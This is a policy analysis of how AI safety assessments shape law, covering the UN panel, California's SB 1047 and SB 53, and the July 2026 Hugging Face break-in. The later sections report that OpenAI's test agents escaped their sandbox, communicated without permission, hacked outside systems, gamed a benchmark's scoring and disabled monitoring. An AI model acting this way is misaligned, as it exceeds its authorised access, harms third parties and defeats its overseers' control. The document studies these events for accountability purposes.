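The ban also spares authors some of the bargaining that weakened the EU expert group's guidelines, but it does not remove politics from an assessment. The IPCC also avoids prescribing policy, and its government delegates still argue over graphs and adjectives. The UN panel is free more because it doesn't need government approval than because of the ban.

The ban on recommendations also failed to keep the support of the United States, which withdrew its backing from one body and voted against the other, even though neither could tell it what to do. A few modest recommendations would hardly have made relations with Washington much worse, but they might have led other countries to withdraw their support from the two bodies.

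The main drawback of banning recommendations is that no government has to respond to the findings. Congress could make the Pentagon respond to the National Security Commission on AI because the commission had recommended specific steps. No one can write a similar requirement for a finding that "evaluation methods are underdeveloped", because a minister can agree with it and change nothing. The ban also makes both bodies hard to hold to account. They can always claim some success because their reports only have to inform people, whereas a campaign group can publicly fail to win its demands.

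Recommendations also tend to reappear in less obvious forms. The UN panel writes that a "balanced approach" to governance would combine binding laws with voluntary measures, and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers and governments. Such a platform would enlarge the role of the UN, which hosts the panel. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), advice the panel itself could not give. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Ressa's warning that humanity would miss out on AI's gains if it stayed on its present course.

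The panel's treatment of the evidence dilemma is a subtler example. The Safety Report describes the risks of both acting too early and waiting. The UN panel's summary mentions only that evidence may arrive too late to be useful, which favours acting soon. The body of the panel's report adds that early decisions would rest on insufficient science, but ministers are more likely to read the summary. If the panel had openly recommended acting early, it would have had to defend that recommendation against the alternatives.

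The ban can also be defended on grounds other than diplomacy, because both bodies found little evidence about which rules work. Experts who recommended a particular law on so little evidence would be giving a political opinion with the authority of science, and if the law failed, governments might trust their next assessment less. This argument is stronger for choices that depend on values, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical research, than for technical questions, such as whether outside testers find more faults when they have deeper access to a model.

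Without breaking their rules, both bodies could set out several policies, estimate what each would achieve and cost, and leave the choice to governments. The Safety Report already does part of this, with about 50 pages on managing risk, including technical safeguards and companies' own safety frameworks. The UN panel plans a brief on governance instruments and how well they work. If the brief compared named policies, officials would have specific options to accept or reject.

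Such comparisons would annoy some governments, and the panel has reason to be careful. Governments cannot edit its reports, but they could end them through the General Assembly, which may decide in 2027 whether to continue the panel's mandate.

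## California: a vetoed bill, a commissioned report and a law

California offers the closest thing to a direct comparison between commissioned and independent work. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which would have regulated the developers of frontier AI models. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill, and advocacy groups had sponsored it. Newsom then asked three academics for a report on the same subject. Wiener drew on the report for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

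SB 1047 relied on warnings that scientists and campaigners had issued on their own initiative. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. SB 53 had many of the same supporters, but they could also cite a report that the governor had requested.

### What SB 1047 required and why Newsom vetoed it

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised SB 1047 in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of the second bill. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training a model, developers would have had to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the whole system down. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor, under standards set by a new state board, and could not have released a model that posed an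 unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death, injury or damage to property, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

Much of the industry opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California also took the unusual step of intervening against it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

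In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

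Newsom had therefore committed himself to some kind of regulation before his experts started work. This is another example of the selection problem, because a report to a governor who has promised to act is more likely to be followed by a law, whatever the report contains.

### The governor's experts

Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Their task also came from the veto. Newsom's office described it in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, wording that closely follows his veto message.

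The governor had less control over the drafting. Twenty-three people are credited on the report, all from universities or the Carnegie Endowment and all acting in a personal capacity. One was Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had helped expose the errors in Amazon's facial analysis software.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concentrated on frontier models in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* because they understood Newsom's request that way. They left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres and many of the ways people can misuse AI. They also declined to argue for or against any particular bill, although the legislature was considering about 30 AI bills when they published their draft.

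The draft came out on 18 March 2025, after 24 outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed it. The public had three weeks to comment. CalMatters, a non-profit news site, reported that a technology trade group was pleased with the draft's attention to existing laws, while some campaigners wanted it to go further. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired an advocacy group that had sponsored three AI bills the year before, thought the draft mostly recommended a wait-and-see approach. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, wanted more specific proposals but called the draft progress.

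The working group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and civil-society groups. In the final version, published on 17 June, Bommasani and colleagues added new evidence that AI models could help novices make biological weapons and could deceive the people testing them. They also discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees, and more strongly criticised using training computation as the only test of which models to regulate. They did not become more specific about legislation, although Stein had asked them to.

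The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also summarises the rejected criticisms, without naming the critics. Some respondents, for example, thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco companies. The UN panel's preliminary report contains no comparable account of disagreements.

### "Trust but verify"

The report has eight principles. The first three concern how to make policy. Officials should weigh AI's benefits against its material risks, use many kinds of evidence, and take care over early decisions because these are hard to reverse. The other five concern what the policy might contain:

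- incentives that reward good safety practices
- more disclosure by developers
- protection for whistleblowers and third-party evaluators
- a system for reporting harmful incidents
- thresholds that suit the purpose of the rule and can change with the technology

Bommasani and colleagues argued that a government need not see harm before it acts. They noted that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They took the term "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report*, a year before the UN panel did, and proposed rules requiring companies to produce the missing evidence as a partial solution. The staff of the Assembly committee then quoted the Safety Report's account of the dilemma in their analysis of SB 53, within eight months of the report's first full edition.

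The case for disclosure drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. But they cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers' average scores for openness were 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on the effects of their models in use.

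The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned, recommended an approach called "trust but verify" and did not oppose regulation. The state would begin with what developers disclose, because they know their models best, but somebody else would have to check it. The report called third-party assessment "essential" and recommended legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest, because companies' terms of service often forbid such tests.

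### SB 53 from January to September 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 five months before the final report, but the bill changed a great deal afterward. The dates and votes below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and most of the descriptions come from legislative analyses and MultiState.

| Date in 2025 | Stage | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Introduced | First version |
| 27 February | Amended in the Senate | Mostly whistleblower protection, with a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute |
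| 28 May | Senate vote, 37 to 0 | No general duty to publish safety protocols |
| 17 June | Final expert report published | |
| 8 July | Amended by Wiener | Published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting |
| 17 July | Amended by the Assembly committee | Capability thresholds and other recommendations from the report |
| 5 September | Amended on the Assembly floor | Narrower duties, lower penalties and no compulsory audits |
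| 12 and 13 September | Assembly vote, 59 to 7; Senate vote, 29 to 8 | Final text |
| 29 September | Signed by Newsom | |

Senator Scott Wiener credited the working group in the title of his press release on the July amendments, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Encode, a sponsor of the bill, said the amendments would "codify" the group's recommendations (Encode AI (2025)).

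The September amendments undid some of this work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They limited the full set of duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead. The amended bill also barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

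Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener told the committee that he had worked "with stakeholders including the administration" on the final amendments, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. So Newsom's office also took part in the negotiations that removed audits, even though his own experts had stressed independent checks. The public record does not show who asked for the audits to be removed.

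### The two bills and the report compared

| Measure | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Protocols required before training, including a means of shutdown; no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Developers should disclose risks, safeguards and the reasoning behind safety decisions | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, but the state sets no minimum standard |
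| Outside audits | Required | Third-party assessment "essential"; legal protection for independent researchers | Not required; large developers must describe their use of outside evaluators |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees may report violations to state officials | Consider covering good-faith reports of risks that break no law; covering contractors has benefits and costs | Covers employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, but not contractors |
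| Incident reporting | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow list of incidents at first | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the relevant authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Thresholds | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Do not use computation alone; be wary of general measures of company size | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
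| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat offences | No amount recommended | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed larger penalties than SB 53. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum for a first offence would have started at about $10 million and risen with the size of the model. SB 53's maximum equals 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to its full duties.

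SB 53 requires each large developer to follow rules that it writes and publishes itself. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company breaks its rules, but a company that writes weak rules takes on few obligations under them.

Committee staff wrote at the start of their analysis that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", but later wrote, more accurately, that it "incorporates some" of them. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were also careful, saying in their statement for the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

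Opponents also used the report. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted its warning about thresholds based on company size. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a small company such as China's DeepSeek could build a powerful model, but legislators kept the revenue threshold. Supporters and opponents could both claim the experts' support because the experts had declined to take sides.

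### Whether the report made the difference

Much of SB 53 comes from SB 1047, which predates the report and already contained safety protocols, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. Wiener might have written most of SB 53 even without help from the governor's experts.

The timing suggests that the report affected the text of SB 53. For its first six months the bill had no general disclosure requirements, and Wiener added them three weeks after the final report. In July he told a committee that the recommendations had gone into the bill "just a few weeks ago" (the transcript is also from CalMatters). He may have been waiting for the report so that he could reintroduce his own ideas with the governor's experts behind them. Even so, a few provisions match the report more closely than they match SB 1047. These include the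 combination of compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public, and the duty to tell the state about risks from models used only inside the company, which Bommasani and colleagues had discussed at some length. Neither idea was unique to the report, but together with the timing they make a good case that it influenced the bill.

It is harder to show that the report helped to get the law adopted. The legislature had passed SB 1047 and the Senate had approved the early version of SB 53 unanimously, so only Newsom had to change his mind. His stated objections to SB 1047 do not explain why he signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only to very large models and ignores where a model is used, and it adds a revenue test. The main changes were that the bill required much less and had the backing of his own experts.

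The lighter burden was probably the more important of the two. Wiener presented SB 53 as "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill", and the audits the experts had advised were dropped after strong opposition. Newsom and Wiener both credited the working group, but Newsom had appointed it and Wiener needed Newsom's signature, so their praise is weak evidence of its influence.

Anthropic's support is a less convincing explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53. The company endorsed the bill in September, after the final amendments, and noted that it would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did. The endorsement gave Newsom some protection against the charge that he was harming the industry. But Anthropic had told him in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and he vetoed that bill. Other companies remained opposed to SB 53, and OpenAI and Meta lobbied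 against it, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

New York shows roughly what might have happened in California without the report. Its legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 without a comparable commission, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to weaken it. A governor could evidently accept a modest disclosure law without appointing a panel. But Hochul could cite California's law as a precedent, while Newsom had to explain why he was signing a bill from the senator whose previous one he had vetoed. The report gave him a respectable reason, which may have been its main contribution to the law's adoption.

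### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first major test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The site also reported that the law did not cover several other incidents in which AI systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations.

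Under the law, an AI system can break into another company's computers without triggering a report, because the break-in may not meet the definition of a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model against its developer that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

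Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It defined an incident by whether it increased the risk of critical harm, so it might have covered the break-in. The late amendments to SB 53 had also limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. But the governor's experts share some responsibility. They had recommended starting with a narrow list because overly broad criteria in other fields had sometimes risked burying important reports among trivial ones.

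Bommasani and colleagues had paired this advice with a safeguard: the agency receiving the reports should review the list often and perhaps have the power to extend it. Legislators adopted the narrow list without the safeguard. The California Department of Technology must review only the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true of which companies the law covers, though even there the department can only advise the legislature.

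The whistleblower provisions have a similar gap. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. SB 53 does not protect outside testers or engineers who have no responsibility for safety risks. Trade groups had argued that California's general whistleblower law already covered AI workers. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, but Bommasani and colleagues had observed that a company can take a serious risk without breaking any law.

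It is too early to tell whether the disclosures are useful. Large developers send summaries of the risks from their internal models to the state, normally every three months. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warned that companies might have to file summaries even when nothing had changed, and that filing them could become a formality. Outsiders cannot check whether it has, because the summaries, like incident reports, are exempt from public-records requests.

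### New York and Illinois

Newsom's signing message described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, says the California law "inspired" both.

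This claim comes from people with a stake in it. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the governor's report and the Carnegie report, and Cuéllar contributed to both. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

The claim is only partly right about New York. The RAISE Act passed the legislature a month before SB 53 contained comparable requirements, so its drafters cannot have copied them. The original version was stricter than California's law, with 72 hours to report an incident and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. California's influence came later and made New York's law milder. Before signing, Hochul negotiated changes that brought the wording closer to SB 53 and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but kept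 the 72-hour deadline.

Illinois went further than California by requiring independent safety audits, which California's legislators had dropped. This idea did not come from SB 53 either. Bommasani and colleagues had noted in 2025 that Illinois was already considering a bill with yearly outside audits. Three large states now share a set of disclosure rules, but some of those rules go back to SB 1047 and to the advocates who sponsored bills in several states at once.

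### A second report and the deadlines of January 2027

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

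The order also convened four outside experts to advise on changes to the state's AI safety laws. One of them, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, had reviewed the draft of the first report. This time the state's Government Operations Agency produced the report itself, in consultation with the experts and the Office of Emergency Services. It was ready by 18 November, about two months after the order, while the first report had taken nearly nine months.

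The new recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are far more specific. The state would set baseline safety standards to replace the rules companies write for themselves. Developers would have to accept independent testing during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model. It could also limit how companies use AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

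The 2024 bill had contained versions of the first three proposals. Newsom's experts came close to the position of the advocates whose bill he had vetoed, and went further on AI that improves itself. The incidents seem to have caused this change more than anything in the first report did. But advocates had kept the proposals in circulation, so officials did not have to invent them in two months.

SB 53 also gives state bodies four tasks with deadlines, which is more follow-up than most of the earlier assessments received:

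| Body | Due by or from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary of the incident reports it has reviewed |
| Attorney General | Yearly anonymised summary of whistleblower reports |
| Department of Technology | Yearly recommendations on which models and developers the law should cover |
| Government Operations Agency | A framework for CalCompute, if the legislature provides the money |

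The first two summaries should show how many reports companies and employees have made, but not which companies the reports concern. In August 2026 the state's tracking page, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, listed no completed CalCompute report. The law does not require the legislature to respond to any of the four documents. Newsom's term ends on 4 January 2027, three days after the deadline, so his successor will have to decide what to do with them and with the November recommendations.

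## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: who assessed it and who acted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to do so. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible.

SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in, but several assessments of it soon appeared. Fortune (2026) described a 23-page post-mortem that Hugging Face published in late July with OpenAI's help. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the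 third at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The UN scientific panel followed on 21 September with its first thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | OpenAI, with oversight from a committee of its board | OpenAI | The panel, under its standing UN mandate |
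| Who paid | OpenAI | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models | Presumably the panel's usual donors |
| Records | Its own systems, logs and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, a copy of the agents' messages, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Not stated; the panel cannot demand company records |
| Who could withhold text | OpenAI | OpenAI, for anything not already public except the terms of the work | No government or UN body |
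| Main conclusion | A "warning shot": safeguards were missing and staff missed early signs | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack | Stopping this incident does not show that people can keep control of AI agents |
| Audience | The public and other developers | OpenAI first, then the public | Governments meeting at the UN |

### The terms METR accepted

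OpenAI had much of the control over METR's report that a government sponsor would have had, though no government requested it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked for the analysis and limited the dates it could cover. The agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, but the investigators could only examine events up to 13 July.

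METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had already proposed for investigating such incidents, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR also wanted outsiders investigating such incidents to trace misbehaviour back to training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both subjects, as well as the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

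Within those limits, access was good and improved over time. Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that their data might be incomplete, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They needed the extra days to trace a random sample of 100 messages, from which they concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

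Three people could not read that much material, so they had AI assistants do most of the analysis. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warned that the assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The researchers found no case of an assistant lying but could not rule it out. The broad findings, such as the number of agents involved, are therefore more dependable than the accounts of what particular agents were thinking.

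OpenAI could also redact the report. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their work and state on the first page whether any unexplained redaction affected their conclusions. They said none did. This safeguard is useful because readers would have learned if the company had cut something important. But OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some background on how the main model was trained and used.

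The company also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. METR takes no payment, but that does not remove this pressure, because an evaluator that needs access to future incidents still has a reason to be gentle.

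A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the sort of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not grant it voluntarily. Wijk and colleagues, who carried out the investigation, called it "an excellent precedent". They had a point, since OpenAI had no obligation to let them in, but other companies can easily ignore the precedent because access is still voluntary.

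The investigators could say more outside the report, and Ajeya Cotra did so in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

### What each assessment added

OpenAI's explanation of why the agents broke in changed over the summer. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had broken in to get the solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but wrongly expected the scoring system to reject it because of how they had got it. OpenAI's August summary included a similar explanation. The company said the outside investigation had informed its own report, so METR may have helped correct the explanation, although OpenAI's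 staff were studying the same records.

On the seventh question, both reports partly blamed the test. Wijk and colleagues cited its creators' estimate that about 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Blaming the test suited OpenAI somewhat, because it shifted attention to the test's design, but it also raised the question of why the company had let powerful agents work on those tasks for days with few safeguards.

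OpenAI's own report was the most damaging on the subjects METR had agreed to leave out. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had also not applied its usual monitoring to the tests. These admissions deserve some weight because they go against OpenAI's interest.

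The more reassuring claims in OpenAI's report deserve less trust. OpenAI said its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it based this on running its monitors on the incident afterwards, having improved them with hindsight. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

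The UN Scientific Panel on AI had the least access of the three and drew the broadest conclusions. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

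METR could not have tested that claim under its agreement with OpenAI. The panel drew on wider research about misaligned agents, and OpenAI had disclosed that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. The concern is therefore reasonable, but much of the public evidence about this model's training comes from OpenAI itself. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that uncertainty about this was no evidence that the systems would stay controllable.

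The panel reviewed practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but did not recommend policies. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a message for the governments then gathering in New York. The break-in and "Pacing the Frontier" explain their leaders' calls for pacing at least as well as the brief does.

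### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides. The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

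Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing what he believes his job requires. There is no public evidence that any of the three was among the nine researchers who spoke to the investigators in the summer, or that the dismissals concerned the Hugging Face investigation.

The case still matters for METR, whose work depends on what insiders are willing to explain. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they asked staff how the company had assembled the data. Even with the transcripts, they could make serious mistakes. They thought a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. After the dismissals, an OpenAI researcher might reasonably answer only the questions an evaluator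 asks.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who talk to a private evaluator. OpenAI and METR could reduce the risk to employees by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, who may speak to the investigators and about what.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging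 its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its introduction, which names neither METR nor the UN panel. The state relies heavily on OpenAI's own words, including the company's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also quotes current and former employees who feared a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Boone adds that the state used two later OpenAI reports, one disclosing that agents had been able to disable monitoring and another finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

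METR's work probably contributed to the lawsuit too. According to Headwaters Wire's summary, the state says later in the complaint that around 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Both figures match those of Wijk and colleagues and are distinctive enough to suggest that they originally came from METR, though the state's lawyers may have found them in press coverage. However, the figures describe the scale of the attack, and the state's case depends more on what OpenAI knew beforehand, which METR had agreed not to investigate.

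OpenAI used the same report in its defence. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and cited the publication of technical and independent reports as part of that effort.

In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. METR and Redwood, which had no legal power, had received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts in under three weeks. One likely reason is that OpenAI could limit what the two groups investigated and published, but could not stop a prosecutor from using the same records against it. The complaint gives only one side, and OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer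 hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the allegation that the company obstructed the investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. The complaint says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its August summary that its own monitoring had led it to the agents' activity and that it then notified Hugging Face. None of the three assessments settles this, because METR's terms excluded how OpenAI handled the incident.

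### The other inquiries

| Who acted | What they did | Latest known position, early December 2026 | Evidence they are known to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Subpoenas, then a lawsuit against OpenAI | No ruling reported | OpenAI's admissions and reports, employees' statements, figures matching METR's |
| Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI in August | No outcome reported | Not public |
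| Four non-profits | Lawsuit against five AI companies in November | No ruling reported | Press reports, in the opening pages |
| Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, then demands for testimony | Inquiry continuing | Not public |
| European Commission | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Formal investigations reportedly planned | The companies' disclosures |

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce records about the July intrusion before the California lawsuit was filed. The non-profits' suit covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with articles from the *New York Times*, the BBC and ABC News about other incidents, as evidence that the July attack was part of a pattern. METR's agreement with OpenAI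 had ruled out investigating whether there was such a pattern.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began its inquiry in the summer and confirmed its subpoenas in mid-October. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The agency has not publicly tied the inquiry to any of the three assessments, and it may not need them because it can compel documents and testimony under oath.

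Johnson reports that METR testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence" among the responses, but does not attribute them to METR's report.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, in a story that Reuters summarised, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The reports cite the companies' disclosures that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, and mention neither METR nor the UN panel.

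Since August, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers. It could therefore examine the safeguards and training that OpenAI had kept out of METR's investigation. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers models being tested internally, and the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

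## Who has to act on a report's findings

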